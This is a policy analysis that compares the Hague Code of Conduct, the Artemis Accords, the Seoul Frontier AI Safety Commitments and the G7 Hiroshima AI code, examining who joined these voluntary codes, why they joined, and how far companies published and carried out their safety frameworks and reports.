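In May 2010 the United States relented and promised notice of commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of long-range missile launches, according to a confidential note obtained by the Associated Press and reported in Arab News. A diplomat expected Russia to resume its own notices in turn. Both key parties had therefore belonged to the Code for more than seven years before the United States began notifying through it. Russia's withdrawal of its notices may have helped to change the American position, and the nuclear arms treaty the two countries had signed a few weeks earlier probably helped as well.

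Notifications have since proved fairly durable. According to Brockmann and Héau, they continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though delegates walked out of that year's meeting and it ended early. But the Code sets no deadline for notifications and doesn't firmly define which launches count, so a subscriber can do very little and still claim to comply.

Brockmann and Héau conclude that the Code's effect on missile proliferation is "difficult to discern". The number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, but many of the states that gave them up were scrapping old Soviet weapons, and the number of missile types in service rose.

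### Why India joined in 2016

India is the one clear case of a major missile power that first refused the Code and later accepted it. PRIO's *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* recounts that India took part in the negotiations, declined to subscribe, and later set out to join all the main export-control groups. These include the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control trade in nuclear technology.

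India applied to the MTCR in 2015, and Italy blocked it that October. *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* (Davenport, 2015) quotes an official at the meeting as saying that the objection was probably unrelated to missiles. At the time, India was holding Italian marines over the killing of an Indian fisherman. The second marine flew home on 29 May 2016, and The Hindu quoted sources saying that Italy had stopped blocking consensus. India announced its subscription to the Hague Code on 2 June. *This time, no objection to India's MTCR membership* (King's College London, 2016) reports that the deadline for objections to India's application passed four days after that announcement without any. The MTCR completed India's admission on 27 June, according to *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (Arms Control Association, 2016).

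Given those dates, India's decision to subscribe was very likely related to its application. It is less clear that subscribing got the application approved, since Italy's veto was the known obstacle and the return of the marine removed it. The Hindu described the subscription as giving India's effort "a boost", which seems about right, because subscribing let existing members say that India accepted their norms.

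India also gave up little by joining the Hague Code. The Wire's *India Joins Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked about India's Agni missiles, said joining would not affect national security "in any manner, whatsoever". India had already been exchanging notices of missile tests with Pakistan since 2005.

India stayed out of the Hague code for more than thirteen years while membership grew past 130, and joined when doing so might help it enter another group that offered benefits to its members. The number of subscribers therefore doesn't explain its choice. This kind of incentive has limits. India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the more valuable club, when the Arms Control Association reported on its entry into a third export-control group, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

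Nobody has found a comparable offer for China. In July 2026 it test-fired a submarine-launched missile that came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. It had warned several countries, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only hours ahead and lacked detail. The following month the United States and forty other countries, all subscribers to the Code, called for at least 24 hours' notice and listed the same details that the Code specifies. China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political" and said that neither the Code nor his country's past voluntary notices bound it, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The subscribers could base their complaint on a shared standard, but they did not persuade China. China does exchange notices with Russia under a 2009 bilateral agreement,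 which suggests that it objects less to giving notice than to doing so under this Code.

### The Artemis Accords

NASA, the American space agency, and the US State Department drafted the Artemis Accords to accompany NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Eight governments signed in October 2020: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates. The Accords create no legal duties, but they build on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which is legally binding. Signatories agree to be open about their plans, share scientific data, help astronauts in distress and limit debris. They also agree to coordinate through "safety zones", areas around a lunar site where others give notice before operating. The most disputed clause states that extracting resources in space is not in itself a claim to territory, which the treaty forbids.

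The Artemis Accords began with a small group of partners of the United States and grew sevenfold in under five years, reaching 23 signatories by the end of 2022, 52 by the end of 2024 and 56 in July 2025. The Hague Code began with far more members and has grown slowly.

Part of the difference is that the United States had something to offer. NASA said at the outset that countries would have to sign to take part in the Artemis programme. For a country with a small space agency, signing is an easy way to get regular contact with NASA, a place at meetings where signatories discuss how to apply the principles, and some prestige at home. It doesn't guarantee a contract or a seat on a spacecraft. NASA gave a Canadian a place on the crew of Artemis II, the lunar flyby launched in April 2026, under a separate agreement in which Canada would supply a robotic arm for a planned station in lunar orbit,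 a contribution few signatories could match.

American officials recruited governments one at a time, often at events that were already drawing attention. Nigeria and Rwanda became the first African signatories at a summit of African leaders in Washington in December 2022. India signed in June 2023, during its prime minister's state visit, when the two governments also announced plans to send an Indian astronaut to the International Space Station. As with the Hague Code, India stayed out until joining came with something it wanted. France and Germany also held back at first, then signed in 2022 and 2023 respectively. The Accords have thus gained more latecomers with real capabilities than the Hague Code has, though India, France and Germany were all on good terms with Washington.

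China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. Russian officials objected early on that the Artemis programme was too centred on the United States. China, the most important absentee, could expect little from signing. A 2011 American law bars NASA from most direct cooperation with Chinese bodies without special approval, so the main club benefit is unavailable to China. In 2021 China and Russia announced a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, and began recruiting partners, including Pakistan, Venezuela and South Africa. Thailand and Senegal have joined both camps, so small states don't always have to choose between them.

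The split matters most for the safety zones. Both projects aim for the region around the Moon's south pole, where there may be ice, and the most likely dangerous misunderstanding is between an American and a Chinese mission. The Accords cover only the American side. The Outer Space Treaty still binds China and Russia, and it requires states to consult before activities that could harmfully interfere with others. No treaty sets a comparable minimum for AI developers.

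There is little evidence yet on whether signatories of the Artemis Accords keep their promises. Most have never sent anything to the Moon, and the Accords have no secretariat that collects annual reports, so participation for these countries involves little more than signing.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments that subscribe to the Hague Code control their own armed forces and normally license the companies that launch rockets from their territory. That is why the United States could promise, in its 2010 note, to give notice of commercial launches as well as military ones. But a government that signs an AI declaration may have no power to license developers and no legal right to know what they are training.

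Launches are also hard to hide. Taiwanese sources could say roughly where the Chinese missile came down in July 2026, although no scheme obliges China to tell them. The Hague Code can work without inspectors partly because other states have satellites and radar, and would probably notice if a subscriber failed to announce a long-range test. A training run takes place inside a data centre, and outsiders who learn of it still can't see which safety tests the developer ran or what the tests found. An AI code that copied the Hague Code's confidential self-reporting would lack the outside observation that makes such reports useful.

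The Code also changes too slowly for AI. Subscribers make every decision by consensus. The Code does not cover cruise missiles. The number of states that have them grew from 3 in 2002 to at least 25 in 2022, and subscribers were still discussing whether to include them. They could not even agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a code that 145 governments must agree to change would soon cover the wrong risks.

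The Hague Code asks governments to announce launches and to show restraint in building missiles. Announcing a launch is easy, and subscribers eventually complied with that part. Restraint would have been a major sacrifice, and the United States explained on the first day why that clause would not limit it. The promise in the Seoul commitments not to release a model that is too dangerous is much more like the restraint clause than the announcement clause.

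## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

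### How the hosts assembled the list

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) praises the list of signatories but does not describe the negotiations behind it. The text of the commitments still explains a good deal about why companies signed, because most of them had already promised much of what it contains. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fifteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments from the Biden administration in July and September 2023. Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories were among them. The Seoul text's list of "current best practices" covers the same eight subjects in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI against "the world's greatest challenges".

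The main new element was the safety framework, which companies had almost nine months to write. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies of this kind before the summit. OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs said in the British announcement that the commitments would promote practices like the framework her company had adopted the year before.

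The signatories wanted different things from the code. Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives", while Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, hoped the commitments would "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Both hopes were compatible with a text that had no penalties and let each company choose its own thresholds.

The seven companies that had made no commitments to the White House were Mistral, xAI and all five from Asia and the Middle East. South Korea's role as co-host probably helped to recruit Naver and Samsung. The British announcement gave the most prominence to Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, naming them before the full list. They gave the hosts developers from China and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments were not among those behind the leaders' Seoul Declaration, as reproduced by the Australian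 Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Zhipu also joined when none of its Chinese rivals had, and membership helps a company's reputation most when its rivals have not joined.

### Later joiners and the developers still outside

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the number of companies to twenty. MLex noted the increase in Chinese companies from one to three.

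DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's leading developers, had not signed the commitments as of 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The other seven leading companies in the index had all signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the Seoul text and a set of Chinese industry pledges, so a Chinese developer could make much the same promises at home. This may have given DeepSeek and Alibaba less reason to sign a code launched by two foreign governments.

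### The three outcomes

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Five of the paragraphs fall under the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Two of these five cover the thresholds and the promise not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. Under the other three, a company assesses risk before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also explains which safeguards it will use, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy), and keeps investing in its ability to do all this.

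The second outcome is accountability, and its single paragraph covers only accountability inside the company. Companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources, and to keep reviewing their internal governance, but they don't promise to answer to anyone outside.

The third outcome is transparency. Companies agree to publish how they are carrying out the other commitments. They also agree, again "as appropriate", to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, some of the sensitive details they don't publish. In the last paragraph, they agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence, so a company could comply by explaining that nobody outside takes part.

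The whole text, as AGORA reproduces it, applies only to frontier models, so a signatory whose models fall behind the frontier could argue that most of it no longer applies to the company.

### Who published a safety framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU (2025), the United Nations telecommunications agency. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that had been tracking the companies' progress, announced that most of the original sixteen had not met at least one part of the commitments. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI.

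METR keeps a running list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early copy has eleven, including a draft from xAI. That copy must predate 15 April 2025, because it still includes the trial version of OpenAI's framework, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives that date for the second version. *Indicator Risk Governance* also dates xAI's finished framework to 20 August, more than six months late. By December 2025 METR had added Nvidia, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories.

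| Safety framework | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | |
| Published by mid-April 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft only) | Magic |
| Published later in 2025 | | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

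IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

The most recent count of all twenty signatories dates from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had already observed in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, the two companies the British government named first, were still missing from METR's list at the end of 2025. Their signatures made the code look global, but neither has given outsiders anything to compare with its promises.

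Only 60 per cent of signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, but they included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which together account for a large part of frontier development. The published frameworks therefore cover a larger share of frontier development than of signatories. The exact share of development can't be calculated because nobody has published how much computing power each signatory uses.

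### What the frameworks contain

Some of the published frameworks leave out what the companies promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised thresholds and a commitment "not to develop or deploy" models that exceed them. On a strict reading, six of the twenty signatories had published frameworks with these elements by December 2025. If a promise to halt either development or deployment is enough, the figure is nine.

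G42, Microsoft and Cohere have all published safety frameworks, but their thresholds also differ in what they measure. For biological weapons, G42 watches for a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience to develop one. Microsoft grades models from low to critical by how much they help people with different levels of skill. Cohere's framework deals mainly with more familiar harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

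*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve documents on how well they would manage catastrophic risks. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent. More seriously, the frameworks' commitments are often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

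There is even less evidence about companies' conduct. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described it as unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put their frameworks into practice. By July 2026, the institute listed Meta's framework as substantially implemented and Google DeepMind's as in progress. Over the same period, it moved xAI's from substantially implemented to in progress. At least some of these ratings rest on companies' answers to a survey, and xAI did not answer the latest one, so the change in its rating may reflect missing information as much as a change in its conduct.

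### How companies kept their promises to the White House

The Seoul text repeats the eight subjects of the White House commitments, so the best evidence on whether signatories keep their promises comes from that earlier code. Wang and colleagues scored the fifteen companies that signed it in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. On red-teaming, for example, one indicator covered tests by the company's own staff, another covered tests by outsiders, and a third covered whether the tests addressed all the listed dangers.

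Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A score of zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, so a company that acted in private gets no credit. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The scores therefore measure both conduct and disclosure, and probably understate conduct.

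The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, while Apple came last with 13.3.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, and the figures differ only because Palantir gets zero in one and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. The next weakest area, with an average of 34.4 per cent, was rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply there, because a company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through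 agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The highest average, 92.2 per cent for marking AI-generated images and sound, is misleading because half of the companies had no models that produced either and generally received a full score for that reason. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9 per cent, still the best result for any commitment. Many of these companies were already following an industry standard for labelling content.

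Wang and colleagues recommend that future codes specify what counts as fulfilment, give different duties to different kinds of company, and require a public report within a set period, such as six months. The Seoul commitments, which predate these recommendations, already set a deadline for a public document, but they did much less to specify what counts as fulfilment.

### Whether signing changed conduct

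The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. The first group had more than fifteen months to prepare, only two more than the second. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that its members' practices already suited the commitments, which would mean that careful companies signed first.

In the same study, however, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7. The six are all the July signatories except Inflection AI, which scored only 36.7 per cent, below the average of the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that size, money or help from the forum mattered more than signing early.

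Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain those. The case for an effect rests on the nine companies that published their first framework afterwards. All but one did so by mid-April 2025, and several of the documents appeared in the days around the Paris summit. It seems unlikely that Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and Naver would all have produced the same unusual type of document within a year if they hadn't promised to. Customers and expected regulation may also have pushed them to publish, but the deadline of 10 February came from the Seoul commitments.

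Signing was neither sufficient nor necessary for publishing a framework. Some signatories published nothing, while Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese laboratory that did not sign, published a detailed risk management framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, according to AI Frontiers. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which also did not sign, had no framework by mid-2026. Twenty signatories and a handful of comparable non-signatories are too few for the kind of statistical test that King and Lenox ran on thousands of chemical plants.

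On this evidence, the commitments probably led several companies outside the top three to write and publish a policy they would otherwise have written later or not at all. There is much less reason to think the commitments changed how the top three tested or released models.

Later conduct is even harder to attribute to the code, because the law now requires similar conduct. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The Seoul commitments may have contributed to the law, since legislators could require a type of document that a dozen companies had already shown they could produce.

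### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Until early 2026 the policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's web page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has since changed several more times, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest.

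Semafor's headline gives the commercial reason for the change, and the exception for close competitors also implies a safety argument. If Anthropic stops while a rival a few months behind carries on, the same dangerous capability still reaches the world, from a company that may take less care with it. Anthropic would lose revenue and influence, and the public would gain a short delay at best. Anthropic would be like the adherent in the five-developer example, which keeps paying for its precautions while an outsider takes its business. A company that is well ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken, which would explain why the exception depends on the size of the lead.

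Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when the race is close. A company with a comfortable lead is under little pressure to cut corners, so a promise to pause only when it is ahead applies when it is least needed. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from such pledges a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Although the reviewers criticised Anthropic for falling below its own earlier standard, they still gave it the best overall grade of the nine companies, a C+, and the best grade for its safety framework, a B−.

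Anthropic's closest American rivals, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had all signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models above their thresholds. That promise has no exception for competition. Anthropic would have had little need for its own exception if it had expected its rivals to honour the promise, so it seems to have concluded that they would not keep it. The rivals had reason to conclude the same about Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some of the four have made their restraint depend on what competitors do.

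Whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. Signatories may change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy, if they give public reasons. But a clause that a signatory can rewrite when competition makes it hard to keep commits it to very little. Nobody has the authority to settle the question. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories as the weakest institutional design of the six. It includes them because, in Rost's view, they are the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

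In the following months, the company acted more cautiously than the new wording required. Anthropic's Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and the Future of Life Institute cites it as an example of a model that its developer judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. A company may hold a model back because it fears liability, a scandal or its own government, regardless of its policy. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it.

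By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. The head of Google DeepMind said he would also support a pause. The condition set by Anthropic and OpenAI is close to a minimum-participation rule, which would answer the objection that a lone developer achieves nothing by stopping. But such a rule needs written terms specifying who must join and when the duty begins. The Future of Life Institute points out that the companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and that none of them has committed to moving first.

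## The Hiroshima code of conduct, its company reports and its Friends Group

Organisations that take part in the G7's Hiroshima code report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, which asks them all the same questions and publishes their answers. By contrast, METR and other outsiders had to find and count the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. Japan chaired the G7 when the Hiroshima process began in May 2023, and has since recruited governments from outside the G7 into a Friends Group that supports the code. By the spring of 2026 the Friends Group had 66 members, but only 25 organisations had published a report.

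### What the code covers

The code has nine actions besides the testing in Action 1 and the public reports in Action 3. Under Action 2, organisations should watch for misuse and new vulnerabilities after release, perhaps by offering prizes to outsiders who find flaws. Under Action 4, they should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers and public authorities. Action 5 covers risk-management policies, and Action 6 covers security, including protecting model weights from a company's own staff. Action 7 covers watermarks and other ways to help people recognise AI-generated content. The remaining four are about funding safety research, using AI on problems such as climate change and education, helping to develop technical standards, and taking care with personal data and copyrighted material.

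The code also includes a general prohibition on developing or deploying systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", among other harms. But it doesn't define a substantial risk or, unlike the Seoul text, require companies to set their own thresholds.

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is open to endorsement by companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. Many of the others could act on the later clauses without training a frontier model. The code also lets governments carry out the actions in their own ways. This makes it easy to support, so the list of organisations that have reported is very mixed.

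### How an organisation reports

The G7 promised monitoring tools in October 2023 but had none ready. In March 2024 its ministers, meeting in Trento, Italy, gave the OECD the job of developing them. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024), experts from businesses, universities and civil society in G7 countries contributed to a draft questionnaire, which the OECD tested that summer. The finished version opened on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit.

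*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent review of the first round, explains that an organisation may report only if it comes from an OECD member, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) or a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026, thirteen Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, did not clearly meet any of these conditions. The Emirates are the most important of the thirteen for coverage, because G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute had both signed the Seoul commitments. China also appears to meet none of the conditions, which would make DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu ineligible.

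An eligible organisation then answers 39 questions in seven sections. The first three sections cover identifying risks, managing them and documenting systems for users. The other four cover internal governance, marking AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Most questions concern the organisation as a whole rather than one model. The first version had no page limit.

The organisation must answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible place, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under a Hiroshima brand.

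This listing is the code's main club benefit, but the OECD limits what a company can claim from it, and does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify that it follows the code. The OECD may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for further information, gives false information or acts contrary to its own report. Removal is a stronger formal sanction than anything in the Seoul commitments, but the OECD's staff don't look for false claims, so somebody else would have to discover them. The yearly deadline also looks flexible. The pilot's rules require a report at least every twelve months, but when the OECD launched the new version it only invited organisations to update theirs annually.

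The arrangement relies on self-assessment, as Responsible Care did, but anyone can read the Hiroshima reports, so a customer or journalist can compare a company's answers with its behaviour. It has no outside audit of the kind ISO 14001 requires. As a small step towards one, Bogen and colleagues suggest that each organisation disclose which parts of its report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what result.

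The Hiroshima process has one advantage over the Seoul commitments. An organisation gets onto the brand list only by committing to the code and completing a report, whereas several Seoul signatories took credit for signing and then published nothing.

### From the pilot to 25 reports

Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in the pilot in the summer of 2024. At the launch the following February, thirteen companies promised to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All of them except Amazon were among the seventeen organisations in the first wave of reports. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American civil society group that supports the process, lists those seventeen.

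| Date | Participation |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 20 organisations in the pilot |
| 7 February 2025 | 13 companies pledge to report |
| 22 April 2025 | 17 organisations in the first wave of reports |
| Early May 2025 | 19 reports |
| Late November 2025 | 24 reports |
| 4 May 2026 | 25 reports |
| 28 May 2026 | More than 50 organisations pledge to report under version 2.0 |

The number of reports grew by only six in the year after May 2025, and by May 2026 barely more organisations had reported than had taken part in the pilot. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire had submitted a report. In December 2025 the G7's ministers expressed interest in the questionnaire's "continued uptake" and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

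Nine of the 24 organisations that had reported by November 2025 were Japanese and seven were American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The first wave included telecommunications companies, a consultancy and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

The first wave also included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four carry out a large share of frontier development, so the reports already covered a considerable part of it in April 2025, when there were fewer than twenty. Meta and xAI are the most important American developers missing from both the first wave and the published pledges for version 2.0. No Chinese developer appears on either list. Amazon, Cohere and Mistral pledged to report under version 2.0. Mistral's pledge is the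 most interesting because the company had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic is not on the list of pledges, but it was in the first wave and told the Friends Group in March 2026 that it reported on its Responsible Scaling Policy through the Hiroshima framework. Its absence is therefore not a refusal. Companies that pledge may also not report, as Amazon's pledge of February 2025 showed.

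### What the reports reveal

The OECD analysed twenty reports in September 2025, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results in ten findings. Organisations that build highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had made much progress with watermarks and similar tools. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through their contracts, which outsiders don't see.

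These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves. The OECD could not confirm that a company ran the tests it described, and it called its insights preliminary. It also designed the questionnaire, so its description of the exercise as a "quiet but significant revolution" deserves some caution.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available by late November, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. They found that most organisations described their procedures without clearly separating what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. The organisations mentioned red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates or benchmark results, that would let a reader judge how well these worked, and even the relatively detailed answers were hard to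 verify.

The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change or delete.

Frontier developers did not necessarily provide the most detail. Some developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) relied on policies and system cards they had already published, and were vague about how these worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may reveal less in a form like this, even though they have the staff to reveal more. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, the American think tank that published the review. If anything, this makes the criticism of large developers more credible.

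The questionnaire was partly to blame, because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, and a company could answer by saying that it had a policy. On privacy, for example, organisations gave few details of how they kept personal information out of training data. The first version of the questionnaire also let them describe their processes at length without addressing the dangers of their own systems.

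Some organisations said they took part to show governments that they supported international norms, while others wanted to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. Several told the OECD that writing the report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is the best available evidence that reporting changed anything inside these organisations, but it is self-reported and does not show that any of them tested a model more thoroughly or delayed a release.

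Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that conceals it. But if readers can't compare companies, a developer gains little reputation from being more careful than its rivals. Bogen and colleagues observe that some companies may also resist comparison because it would expose their shortcomings.

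Law may have shaped the practices in the reports more than the code did. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes that organisations emphasised EU legislation's influence on their AI governance. CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability, but in June 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights clear legal protection. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lies between voluntary commitments and enforceable law, since it offers companies a legal advantage for signing.

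### Version 2.0 and the question of coverage

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. According to the OECD (2026), it is also simpler and more structured, takes account of newer technology such as AI agents, and lets organisations refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue. Participants in the first round had asked for several of these changes.

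The simpler form should help small firms most. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may know little about how the model was trained and have nobody who works on policy. Bogen and colleagues found that small developers often gave good answers on testing but thin ones on governance. A form designed for companies that build on others' models saves them from repeatedly explaining why a question doesn't apply, as the Hague Code's "Nil Form" did for states without missiles.

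Version 2.0 of the questionnaire improves on its predecessor but still has a serious gap, because it doesn't require an organisation to disclose which risks it faces or which measure addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe a committee, a review process and a training programme without naming anything that might go wrong. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which makes this assessment, studied what the world's hundred largest companies publish about AI and found that 71 reported some measure against AI risks but rarely connected it to a particular risk. The study recommends that companies report against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 practices in a framework from the American standards agency NIST, and state the risk that each control addresses.

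More than fifty organisations pledged to use the new version, twice the number that had reported before. Only about half a dozen of them train models near the frontier. The others include Zalando, an online clothes shop, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The OECD presented the revision as a way to reach beyond large model developers.

These additions increase coverage very little. One report each from Meta and xAI would increase it more than reports from all the listed firms that train no frontier models.

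Wider participation may still be useful. Many harms depend on how a hospital or bank uses a model, and the model's developer can't report on that. Reporting might also become so common that customers start asking why Meta hasn't done it. But people can't learn much about how a frontier developer handles dangerous capabilities from a brand it shares with a school and a clothes shop, so the brand may be worth less to the developer.

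The pledges and early reports also suggest that a government that cares about the code can persuade companies at home to report, and this may work better than a general invitation from an international organisation. No French organisation was among the 24 that had reported by November 2025. Half a year later, when France held the G7 presidency and the launch took place in Paris, a large share of the organisations on the list of pledges were French. Japan, which started the process, supplied more of the early reports than any other country. India's Infosys pledged after co-hosting an event on the framework with the OECD, Japan and Microsoft in New Delhi in February 2026.

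The OECD set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to count towards its next analysis, which should show how many of the fifty kept their pledge.

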